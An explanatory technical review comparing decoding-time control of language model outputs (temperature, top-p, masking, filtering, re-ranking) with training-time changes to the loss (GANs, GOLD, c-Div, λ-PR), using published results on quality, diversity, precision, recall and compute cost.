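# Training-time versus post-hoc control of language model outputs

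## Two places to intervene, and what it means for one to dominate the other

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. The result often has faults that developers want to fix, such as repetition, overused phrases, and wrong or unsafe answers. They can intervene in two places. Post-hoc control, or control at decoding, leaves a finished model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) as they are and changes which words or complete outputs reach the reader. Training-time control changes the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, so that the weights change and the model itself writes differently.

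Neither approach is new, and developers commonly use both on the same model. Comparing them takes care because they change the model's probabilities in different ways and use resources at different times.

### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them sum to 1. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, if the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first,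 the pair has probability 0.1.

Training sets the scores by maximum likelihood. The model processes a large body of text, and at each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6. An optimiser repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) identifies two consequences. First, the loss becomes very large wherever the model gives almost no probability to something people do write, so training spreads a little probability over nearly everything. Second, the loss has no term for facts about the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct or wanted. A model can therefore meet its objective well and still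 produce overused phrases or confident errors.

Decoding turns the probabilities into text. At each step a program may first alter the probabilities, and then it draws one token at random in proportion to them. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. If the program doesn't alter the probabilities, it samples exactly from the trained model, including the implausible tokens. If those together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a passage of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and the rest of the text has to continue from that mistake. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead, which tends to give flat, looping text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, explain why with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence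 of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical run contains many tails.

Most practical settings lie in between. Temperature is a constant that divides every score before the softmax. A value below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a value above 1 flattens it, which makes poor tokens more likely along with good ones. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, so the set shrinks where one continuation is obvious and grows where many are plausible. A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens or sequences that already occur in the text. A ban list reduces the probability of listed tokens to zero or close to it.

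Other methods act on finished outputs. Filtering discards outputs that fail a test and usually draws again. Re-ranking, or best-of-N, draws N outputs and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. Preference tuning instead changes the model's weights, using judgments of which of two outputs is better. It uses these judgments either through a reward model that imitates them (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly (direct preference optimisation, DPO). It usually adds a penalty for moving far from the reference model, which is the model before tuning. Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, which leaves outside users with only the provider's settings and their own filtering.

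### The filter as conditioning

Filtering looks crude, but its effect on the probabilities is exact. Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces output y, and a for the passing mass, the total probability of all outputs that pass the test. If the program redraws until something passes, then

p(y | pass) = p(y) / a

for every output that passes, and zero for the rest. This is ordinary conditional probability. Since each draw passes with chance a, the expected number of draws per accepted output is 1/a.

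A model might have three possible outputs: A, which nobody wants, with probability 0.70; B with 0.27; and C with 0.03. A filter that rejects A leaves a passing mass of 0.30, so B rises to 0.27/0.30 = 0.90 and C to 0.10, with an average of 3.3 draws per accepted output. B is still nine times as likely as C. No pass-or-fail test of content can make the two equal, because such a test either passes B or removes it. Randomly rejecting eight of every nine Bs would make them equal, but the developer would have to know the ratio beforehand and would need nearly 17 draws per accepted output. Training doesn't have this restriction, because an objective can specify equal shares of B and C, though the optimiser may not achieve them.

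Keeping the odds fixed is useful when the model's preferences among acceptable outputs are sound. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give the example of two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the model rates South America 100 times as likely as Africa and both sentences pass, the ratio stays at 100. They also prove that, among all distributions that produce only passing outputs, the filtered one is closest to the original model in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. That divergence equals −log a, so a lower a means both a larger change from the original model and more draws on average.

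Training the filtered distribution into the model cannot exactly replace the filter. Kim and colleagues point out that softmax never outputs a true zero, so fine-tuning can make an unwanted text rarer but cannot rule it out. They also prove that, for some models and tests, no model of the usual token-by-token kind can reproduce the filtered distribution. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. It relies on a contrived case, so it gives little indication of how close training can come in ordinary cases.

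Their experiments suggest it can come quite near. The task was to generate 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. At first, about one draw in 435 passed the filter. After they trained the model towards the filtered distribution and kept the filter on top, about one in 2.4 passed, and the variety of the outputs hardly changed. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the outputs overlap in wording (lower is more varied), was 0.315 for pairs of words under the filter alone and 0.342 after training plus filter. Prompting the model to use the word also raised the pass rate, but Self-BLEU rose to 0.438 and the word clustered near the start of the texts.

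### Masking tokens is a different operation

If redrawing is too slow, a developer may prefer masking. At each step, the program sets the probability of any token that would break the rule to zero and rescales the rest. Masking resembles early filtering, but it produces a different distribution than filtering complete outputs does.

Suppose a text can begin with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. The continuation is always acceptable after B, but only 10% of the time after A. Masking allows A because some acceptable texts begin with it, so A keeps its probability of 0.5, and later masking limits what follows to acceptable continuations. Rejecting whole outputs instead lowers A's share. Acceptable texts that start with A have a total probability of 0.05 and those that start with B have 0.50, so A's share becomes 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives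 the general rule that a token's probability after rejection is its original probability times the chance of an acceptable output once the token is in place, divided by that chance before the token is added. Masking checks only whether an acceptable output is still possible after the token, and ignores how likely it is.

Masking and rejection can produce very different distributions. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider a model that gives equal probability to every five-digit binary string and a grammar that accepts 17 of them: all 16 that begin with 1, and 00000. Rejection gives each accepted string a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it is the only accepted string that begins with 0. In prose, masking can produce strained sentences. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language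 Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, forbid words longer than five letters and show a sentence about a 30-year fixed loan reaching "mortg", which then has no natural continuation. Rejection would have made openings that lead to "mortgage" rarer from the start. Masking also doesn't always guarantee that the output satisfies the constraint. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe a program that keeps opening brackets, each legal at the time, and reaches the length limit before closing them.

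Whether masking's distortion of the output distribution matters depends on what the developer needs. Lipkin and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without control, with a fast equivalent of masking, and with a procedure that drew ten complete outputs and discarded the failures. On documents in JSON, a structured data format, accuracy was 68% without control, 78% with the masking equivalent and 85% with whole-output rejection, which took about 1.7 times as long as masking. On strings that had to match a pattern, accuracy was 57% without control, 99% with the masking equivalent and 78% with rejection. The token-level check was exact in this task and accuracy depended only on matching the pattern, so the distortion did no harm. Rejection did worse because sometimes none of the ten outputs matched.

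Programs can bring masking closer to true conditioning, but this can be slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that one such method can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge, and Özgü and colleagues found that the same method took up to 20 times as long as masking. They instead train a small separate predictor, once per grammar, to estimate each token's chance of leading to a valid output. This cut the KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to between a quarter and a fifth of masking's, and took at most 1.25 times as long. It still counts as control at decoding, despite the training, because the language model's weights do not change.

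### What to measure

Claims that one method beats another depend heavily on the metric. Researchers usually measure repetition by counting repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens that occur more than once in a text. This count catches loops but misses a point made twice in different words, and it penalises legitimate repetition, such as a song's refrain or a variable name in a program.

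The most common measure of variety across outputs divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of tokens. Gibberish scores well on it, and long texts score worse than short ones because common words recur. It can also move in the opposite direction from other measures of variety. In *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), a study of models that refine a whole text over several passes, switching one model to top-p sampling raised a distinct-n-gram score from 72.5 to 74.8 but lowered a score based on Self-BLEU, where higher also means more varied, from 48.4 to 42.4.

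Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outputs, regardless of their quality. In the example with outputs A, B and C, filtering removes only the unwanted output, but entropy falls from 1.02 bits to 0.47 bits, which could be mistaken for a serious loss of variety.

Precision and recall measure these separately. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, and recall is the share of all acceptable outputs that the model covers. In the example, filtering raises precision from 0.30 to 1 and leaves recall unchanged. Neither measures balance, so C counts as covered although it appears only once in ten outputs. Recall is also hard to compute when nobody can list every acceptable output. For problems with checkable answers, researchers instead use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*,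 Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train models to write machine-checked mathematical proofs and treat pass@1 as precision and pass@256 as coverage. However, a large k can make a weak model look strong. For example, a model that is right once in a hundred attempts has a pass@256 of 92%, but this helps only someone who can run 256 attempts and recognise the correct one.

The remaining option is to have people or another model judge quality. In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers rated ten replies from each method to each of 100 lines of film dialogue. In the table below, beam search keeps the ten most probable partial replies at every step. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, per token, under a model.

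| Replies | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Perplexity | Distinct 2-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Beam search | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 68.0 | 0.87 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 36.0 | 0.80 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 10.3 | 0.80 |

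The raters found beam search more fluent than the reference replies but about half as interesting, so a study that measured only fluency would have recommended it. Perplexity is a poor substitute for human ratings, since the last two rows differ by a factor of more than three in perplexity and hardly at all in the ratings. It also changes little when a filter is added. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) shows that if a filter lets through a failing text with some small probability ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(1/n) ln ε. With ε at 1% and 100 tokens, perplexity rises by less than 5%, however drastic the filter seems to a user. Human and model judges who see one reply at a time can't tell when a phrase that is charming once appears in every other reply too.

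### Dominance

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure that matters to the application, including cost, and better on at least one. The measures therefore have to be chosen before the options are compared. In the dialogue table, restricting sampling to the ten most likely tokens matches or beats plain sampling at temperature 1.0 on all three ratings, but it produces fewer distinct 2-grams, so it does not dominate unless variety is irrelevant to the application.

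Nearly every method also has an adjustable setting, so comparing methods at only one setting can mislead. Compared with beam search, sampling at temperature 1.0 scores 0.40 lower on fluency but produces more varied text. At 0.7 it scores only 0.19 lower and keeps most of the variety. To compare methods fairly, a researcher runs each one over its range of settings, plots quality against variety, and looks for the Pareto frontier, the settings at which no measure can improve without another getting worse. One method dominates another if its curve lies outside the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, each method is the better choice over part of the range. Kim and colleagues found a clear case of dominance in their "amazing" experiment, which compared ordinary fine-tuning on filtered samples with a method that kept sampling from the improving model, starting from a prompt that asked for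 the word. For every point that ordinary fine-tuning reached, the other method had a point with both a higher pass rate and a smaller distance from the ideal distribution.

Training methods can also have adjustable settings. Kruszewski and colleagues train models to match the filtered distribution and vary how strongly training penalizes missing some correct answers relative to producing wrong ones. The resulting models range from high coverage to high precision. They draw the frontier as the outer edge of the convex hull, with straight lines between neighbouring models. This is reasonable because a developer can randomly send each problem to one of two models and obtain any weighted average of their results. Each model on the frontier needs its own training run, whereas anyone can change a temperature in a moment. A retrained model also still needs a decoder, so comparing it at the default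 temperature with a carefully tuned filter on the old model measures the effect of tuning as much as the effect of training.

### Paying per output or paying once

Filtering requires extra compute for as long as the model is used, whereas retraining requires most of its compute at the start. If each output passes the filter with probability a = 0.2, an accepted output takes five draws on average, four of which are rejected. Suppose that retraining takes as much compute as generating a million outputs, and that the retrained model always passes. The two methods then break even after 1,000,000/4 = 250,000 accepted outputs. In general, the break-even point is the retraining compute, measured in generated outputs, divided by (1/a − 1). At a = 0.9, only one draw in ten fails, so the break-even point rises to nine million accepted outputs.

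If the retrained model still fails sometimes and the filter stays on, retraining saves the difference between the old and new numbers of draws for each accepted output. Kim and colleagues drew 800,000 samples in training and cut the draws per accepted text from 435 to 2.4. For a rare property like this one, filtering alone therefore takes more samples than retraining after only about 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the computation that updated the weights.

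This arithmetic applies only to methods that redraw. A temperature change or a repetition penalty adds almost no computation per token, so retraining will never use less, however heavily the model is used. The only reasons to train instead are quality and variety. Redrawing also takes time. At a = 0.2, about one request in nine fails ten times in a row, and the user has to wait unless the program runs the draws in parallel. Training only has to be done once if the model and the rule stay the same. A developer who revises the rule every month needs those 250,000 accepted outputs within the month to make up for the computation used in training.

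## Raising the temperature versus changing the loss

Whether a new training objective outperforms a simple change of temperature has depended on whether the goal is better text or more varied text. When researchers wanted better text and could give up some variety, an ordinary model at a lower temperature beat models trained with a far more elaborate objective. Raising the temperature to get more variety worked poorly. Changing the objective did better on several tasks, though it often greatly reduced quality.

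### Adversarial training and the temperature sweep

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to improve on maximum likelihood with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator, which writes text, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a text came from the generator or from a person. The generator is trained to write text that the discriminator classifies as human. Researchers aimed to remove exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In likelihood training the model always predicts the next token of a human text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. A GAN's generator continues its own text during training too.

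GANs came from image generation, where a small change to a pixel produces a small change in the discriminator's estimate, so the optimiser can use the gradient of that estimate to update the generator. Tokens are discrete and can't change slightly, so many text GANs used reinforcement learning instead, with the discriminator's estimate as the reward.

Papers on these systems reported better text than likelihood training produced, but nearly all of the early ones measured only quality. A common test used artificial data from an "oracle", a small network with fixed random weights. Researchers can compute the oracle's probabilities exactly, so they scored each generator by the average negative log-probability of its text under the oracle, where lower is better. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) compared the published scores with those of an ordinary likelihood-trained model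 at three temperatures.

| Model | Negative log-probability under the oracle |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model ranks last at temperature 1.0 but beats every GAN at 0.4. It does better still at 0.001, even though it then writes the same text every time. BLEU, the usual score for how realistic text is, didn't penalize repetition either. It counts how many of a text's word sequences also occur in human writing, so a model that keeps repeating one good sentence gets a perfect score.

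Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model over a range of temperatures and compared the resulting curves of quality against variety. On the artificial data, they measured variety by the probability that a generator gave to unseen texts from the oracle, which drops sharply when the generator stops covering some of them. They also built their own GAN from the best features of several published ones and tried 300 configurations of it, and 50 of the likelihood model. The likelihood model still had higher quality than the GANs at every level of variety. Only cooperative training, whose objective is close to likelihood, matched it, but that method was more complicated and did worse on real text.

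The real text consisted of news sentences. At temperature 0.8, the likelihood model had a BLEU score of 0.32 for five-word sequences and a Self-BLEU score of 0.41. LeakGAN scored 0.27 and 0.51, so it was both less accurate and less varied. SeqGAN scored 0.09 and 0.27, which made it more varied but much less accurate than the likelihood model, so a comparison at one temperature could not have ranked the two. The likelihood model came out ahead when the comparison used its full temperature curve.

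BLEU is a doubtful guide to quality. When Caccia and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's BLEU equalled that of the human text, the sentences were incoherent. The sentences were consistently good only when BLEU was about twice the human figure. They repeated the comparison using the probability that a separate language model gives to the generated text, and then using how well a new model trained on the generated text predicts real text. The likelihood model did better again, which makes the result more convincing, though none of these measures involves a human reader.

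The GANs appeared to succeed because the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Its text became safer and more uniform, which improves scores on a test that measures only quality. Lowering the temperature has the same effect without any training. The best GANs were also those that adversarial training had changed least, with the smallest learning rate and a long period of likelihood training beforehand.

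A temperature used in training does not work like one used at decoding. The LeakGAN paper had suggested that a higher temperature during training would produce more varied text. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in this setting and found that higher temperatures produced less varied text. If training divides every score by two, the optimiser can compensate by doubling the scores. Without the division at decoding, the doubled scores give a sharper distribution than the one used in training.

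These results apply to the GANs of the time. *InitialGAN* (2022) reports the first text GAN to outperform likelihood training without likelihood pretraining. It still trains slowly because the generator must produce text token by token during training, whereas likelihood training can process all the positions of a human text at once. This slowness is a serious handicap on the very large text collections that modern models need.

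### What human readers preferred

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) used human ratings instead of automatic scores, though they compared only decoders. They took 48 openings of 20 words each and generated 30-token continuations with the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The decoders were temperature from 0 to 1, top-p sampling, top-k sampling (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens) and a method that applies temperature to whole sequences. Crowd workers rated nearly 10,000 continuations, which yielded more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons. The researchers compared the decoders at settings with the same entropy.

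Plain sampling from the model had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. As the settings became stricter, ratings rose for all the token-by-token decoders. At the same entropy, these decoders were rated about equally over a wide range and differed only when entropy was low, where top-p came first, top-k second and temperature third. The sequence-level method did worse than the others throughout. Individual raters agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but a smaller trial with two separate groups of raters showed the same preference for top-p. Comparing GANs with the best decoder, rather than just the best temperature, would have been a slightly harder test than the one in *Language GANs Falling Short*.

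Lowering the temperature also helps only up to a point. In a separate test, raters judged 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable under the model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. For 30 tokens, −58 means a typical probability of 14% per token. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable sports reporting, while one with −14 soon began to repeat the opening word for word. Fewer than 0.5% of plain samples were probable enough to fall into the trap, so it matters mainly when a decoder strongly favours probable text.

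Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of plain samples to the training objective. Likelihood training spreads a little probability over nearly everything, so it favours recall over precision. A lower temperature or top-p recovers the precision. On this account, a likelihood-trained model should already produce more than enough variety, and neither of these two studies tested one at a temperature above 1 in the comparison. Caccia and colleagues saw no value in doing so because, they argued, likelihood training doesn't underestimate the entropy of real text.

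### Why heating lowers precision and then recall

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) examined temperatures above 1. They assumed that few tokens can acceptably come next at most positions, because grammar, meaning and facts exclude most of the vocabulary. To estimate how few, they counted the tokens needed to cover 90% of a strong model's probability, using the position in each text where that count was highest. These tokens made up 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems from the CodeContests collection and 3.86% for short stories. Covering 99% of the probability took 8% and 25% of the vocabulary respectively, so the assumption fits code better than fiction.

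Because softmax never outputs a true zero, all the unacceptable tokens keep a little probability. There are a great many of them, and a higher temperature raises them all. This leads to an upper limit on precision. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, L the length of the text in tokens, S the number of acceptable texts of that length and Z the largest gap between any two of the model's scores. At temperature t, no token can have a probability above e^(Z/t)/V, and a text of L tokens multiplies L such probabilities. Adding up over the acceptable texts gives

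precision ≤ (S / V^L) · e^(ZL/t).

As t grows, the exponential approaches 1, and the upper bound on precision approaches the share of all possible texts that are acceptable, which is tiny. Recall has a bound of the same form, but these bounds are of little use at ordinary settings. For example, if one token in a thousand is acceptable at each position and the largest gap between scores is 20, the bound on precision falls below 1 only when the temperature exceeds about 2.9.

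To see what happens at lower temperatures, Verine and colleagues work through an artificial case in which the model is correct at every position of a text except two. At each position, K of the V tokens are acceptable and equally likely in real text. At the first faulty position the model chooses only acceptable tokens but favours some of them and neglects the rest. At the second it treats the acceptable tokens equally but lets a small probability ε leak to the V − K unacceptable ones. Heating helps at the first position, where it evens out the acceptable tokens, and does harm at the second, where it enlarges the leak. Precision at temperature t is

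(1 − ε)^(1/t) / [(1 − ε)^(1/t) + (V/K − 1)^(1 − 1/t) · ε^(1/t)].

The term in V/K causes the harm. Its exponent is zero at t = 1, so it has no effect there, but when t is above 1 the term grows with the number of unacceptable tokens per acceptable one.

A softmax model gives every text some probability, so it would have perfect recall if any nonzero probability counted as coverage. Verine and colleagues therefore use a graded definition of recall with a threshold λ. An acceptable text counts in full if the model gives it at least λ times its true probability, and in proportion if the model gives it less.

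Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens for each acceptable one, the leak is 1%, and half of the acceptable tokens at the first position have 90% of the probability while the other half have 10%. With λ = 0.3, the formulas give the following values.

| Temperature | Neglected half's share at the first position | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
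| 1.3 | 16% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 2.0 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Precision falls as the temperature rises. Recall rises at first because the neglected tokens gain probability, then falls below its starting point because the leak takes probability from every acceptable text, including those that contain neglected tokens. Real text has many positions where the model leaks. With ten of them, precision at temperature 1.3 would be 0.87 to the tenth power, or about a quarter, and much of the early gain in recall would disappear. Raising the temperature helps less when the model is better. Verine and colleagues prove that recall must eventually decline in their artificial case if acceptable tokens are rare or if the model is already close to correct.

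Their experiments follow this pattern. They trained a tiny model to write multiplications of two-digit numbers modulo 97, with some digits deliberately rare in the training data. As the temperature increased, recall rose and then fell, eventually to zero. On stories and on the CodeContests problems, recall rose little or not at all before it declined. On stories, no setting of top-p, or of a method that adjusts the temperature from token to token, raised recall above that of plain sampling. Plain sampling had a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 8.6%, and top-p at 0.9 lowered these to 80.5% and 5.8%.

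### Losses that favour coverage

If raising the temperature can't add coverage, the remaining option is to train for it. The losses that Verine and colleagues study are all forms of likelihood training that weight each token or text. Ordinary training weights every token equally. GOLD, an earlier method, multiplies each token's loss by the square root of the probability the model gives that token. A token at 1% then counts about a seventh as much as one at 50%, so training concentrates on tokens the model already predicts well. GOLD and two other earlier methods, Trunc and TaiLr, favour precision. Verine and colleagues' new losses each adapt one of these three methods to favour recall.

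The loss called c-Div generalises GOLD's weight:

loss = −E[ Σ Q̄(x)^(1−α) · log Q(x) ].

The sum runs over the tokens x of a human text, E is the average over texts, and Q(x) is the model's probability for the token given the text before it. The bar marks a value that the optimiser treats as a constant when it computes the update. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 0.5 gives GOLD. When α is above 1, improbable tokens have larger weights. At α = 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% has a weight of 6.3, while a token with a probability of 50% has a weight of 1.3.

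A perfectly flexible model would minimize the c-Div loss by assigning probabilities proportional to P(x)^(1/α), where P is the true distribution of human text. This is P at temperature α. Training with α = 1.4 therefore aims to flatten the distribution of human text in the same way that decoding at temperature 1.4 flattens the model's imperfect copy of it. A token that never occurs in human text at some position has zero probability there, and flattening leaves it at zero. A real model only approximates the flattened distribution, and flattening makes errors in the training text more likely along with rare good choices.

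TruncR works on whole texts. It skips those to which the model already gives the highest probability, for example the top quarter, and trains on the rest. It sets the cut-off from a running list of recent probabilities. The third loss, λ-PR, works on tokens again. It gives no weight to tokens whose probability already exceeds a threshold, so training focuses on what the model covers poorly. It also gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability, some of which are probably errors in the data. All three losses can run in an ordinary training loop with only the loss weighting changed, without a discriminator or reinforcement learning.

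### What the new losses gained and lost

Verine and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a small open model, on stories from the WritingPrompts dataset and sampled from it at temperature 1. To measure precision and recall, they turned 2,000 generated and 2,000 human stories into lists of numbers that represent their content. Precision is the share of generated stories that fell close to human ones, and recall is the share of human stories that fell close to generated ones. MAUVE scores how closely the generated text as a whole resembles human text, with higher values better.

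| Loss | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| TruncR | 85.5 | 9.3 | 0.073 |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

The λ-PR result is the best evidence for changing the loss. Recall rose by about two-fifths while precision barely changed, which no decoder achieved. The c-Div model gained less recall and lost a third of its precision, so λ-PR was better than c-Div on every measure. Likelihood training still had the highest MAUVE score, so a developer who wanted the closest overall match to human stories would have had no reason to switch.

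The gain in recall sometimes came with a larger drop in precision. With Llama 3.2-3B, a larger model from Meta, λ-PR raised recall on stories from 8.1% to 19.0% and lowered precision from 77.4% to 59.9%. With a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9% and precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. Verine and colleagues also observe that training with their losses can be less stable than training with likelihood. A failed training run has to start again, a risk that changing the temperature doesn't carry.

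On MathQA, a set of short programming problems with checkable answers, they defined precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. This definition can mislead, because recall rises when a model does worse on single attempts but equally well with a hundred. Adding precision and recall gives pass@100. The Olmo results below are at temperature 1 and the Llama results at 0.5.

| Model and loss | pass@1 (%) | Recall as defined | pass@100 (%) |
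|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B, likelihood | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
| Olmo-1B, TruncR | 29.8 | 43.3 | 73.1 |
| Olmo-1B, c-Div | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| Olmo-1B, λ-PR | 6.4 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, likelihood | 8.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, c-Div | 8.2 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, λ-PR | 8.3 | 42.1 | 50.4 |

With Olmo, the ordinary model did best both at one attempt and at a hundred. The higher recall of the new losses came entirely from worse single attempts, and λ-PR, which had worked well on stories, left the model almost unable to answer correctly the first time. With Llama, the new losses did help. About four more problems in a hundred had a correct answer among the hundred attempts, while single-attempt accuracy fell by about half a point.

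These figures compare models at the same temperature, but a fairer test would use the best temperature for each model. Verine and colleagues raised the temperature of the ordinary Olmo model to 1.6, where its recall was highest, and obtained a precision of 20% and a recall of 47%. The c-Div model at temperature 1 had a precision of 21% and a recall of 50%. With Llama, the ordinary model at temperature 1 had a precision of 6.7% and a recall of 49%, while the c-Div model at 0.8 had 8.7% and 49%. So for a developer who wants as much recall as possible, the new loss gives slightly better precision than raising the temperature. The margins are small, though, and the paper reports two different results for what appears to be the same c-Div model of Olmo at temperature 1, with a precision of 30.1% in one comparison and 21% in the other. In both comparisons, the ordinary Olmo model at temperature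 1 also has the higher pass@100.

### Matching the data's entropy without matching the data

The assumption that a likelihood-trained model has variety to spare may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) had open models continue short openings from their training data, then compared the results with the original continuations. A separate network converted each opening and continuation into numbers, which they used to compute how similar each pair of examples was. They then took the entropy of the similarities among openings and continuations together and subtracted the entropy for the openings alone. The difference measures the variety that the openings don't explain, and its exponential can be read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

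For a version of Olmo with about a billion parameters, that number was 339 for the training data, 297 for plain sampling, 287 for top-p at 0.9 and 219 for greedy decoding. Two other families of models showed the same order, and a newer Olmo model with 7 billion parameters still fell 12% short of its data under plain sampling. In a simple word count among 20,000 continuations, the training data mentioned 95 different countries and the Olmo model 83. Caccia and colleagues had assumed that there was no such shortfall. Their result doesn't depend on this, because the GANs were less varied than the likelihood model, so its temperature only had to be lowered to match them. But the shortfall gives developers a reason to use a temperature above 1.

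Wu and Farnia found that Olmo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data. At that setting, 93.0% of the output fell within the range of the real continuations. Under a separate language model, the output was also less predictable than real text, with an average negative log-probability of 4.94 against 4.68. Raising the temperature added the right amount of variety, but some of it was the wrong kind, as we would expect from the artificial case with two faulty positions.

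Their alternative, which they call a projection, did better on the first measure, with 97.9% of the output in range. It works entirely at decoding and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The program draws ten continuations for each opening and gives them equal weights. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to increase entropy while keeping them close to their starting values and holding the total for each opening fixed. No new text is generated at this stage. In one demonstration, with 1,000 sampled continuations of "A vibrant city in Northern America is", Vancouver's share fell from 19.8% to 13.7% and Miami's rose from 1.8% to 4.6%. The method is related to re-ranking, but it spreads its choice over many candidates instead of picking one.

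The study therefore counts against high temperatures and in favour of a better decoder, but it includes no comparison with a changed loss. Its case for the projection is also incomplete. The projected output had a negative log-probability of 3.71, which Wu and Farnia treat as an improvement because lower means more predictable. The real text scored 4.68, so on this measure the projected output was further from the data than the heated output, and the likelihood trap gives a reason to distrust text that is much more predictable than human writing. The comparison also doesn't report the projection's entropy. In another experiment with ten candidates per opening, the projection raised Olmo's effective number of continuations by only about 3%, from 366 to 377, so it may have kept its precision partly by adding much less variety than a temperature of 1.9 does. The projection also needs ten draws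 for every opening and can't promote an answer that appears in none of them.

### Why training lost one comparison and won the other

Temperature rescales every token's logit by the same factor, so it never changes their order. An unacceptable token that the model ranks above a rare good one stays above it at every temperature. Lowering the temperature can still improve precision, because the most likely tokens are mostly good and cooling removes the rest. To improve recall, the decoder has to separate neglected good tokens from bad ones with similar probabilities, and the model's scores don't contain the information to do that. That information is in the training data, and the model can learn more of it only if its weights change.

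GANs were trained to do something that a decoder could already do. GOLD helps test this explanation because it is a loss that favours precision without a GAN's training difficulties. On stories, it reached 99.3% precision and 0.2% recall. In the separate test of decoders by Verine and colleagues, top-p at 0.5 reached 99.6% precision and 0.1% recall with no new training. A stable loss that favours precision therefore seems to add as little to a good decoder as an unstable one does. Difficult training still hurt the GANs, since their curves fell below that of a likelihood model sampled at lower temperatures, which they could have matched.

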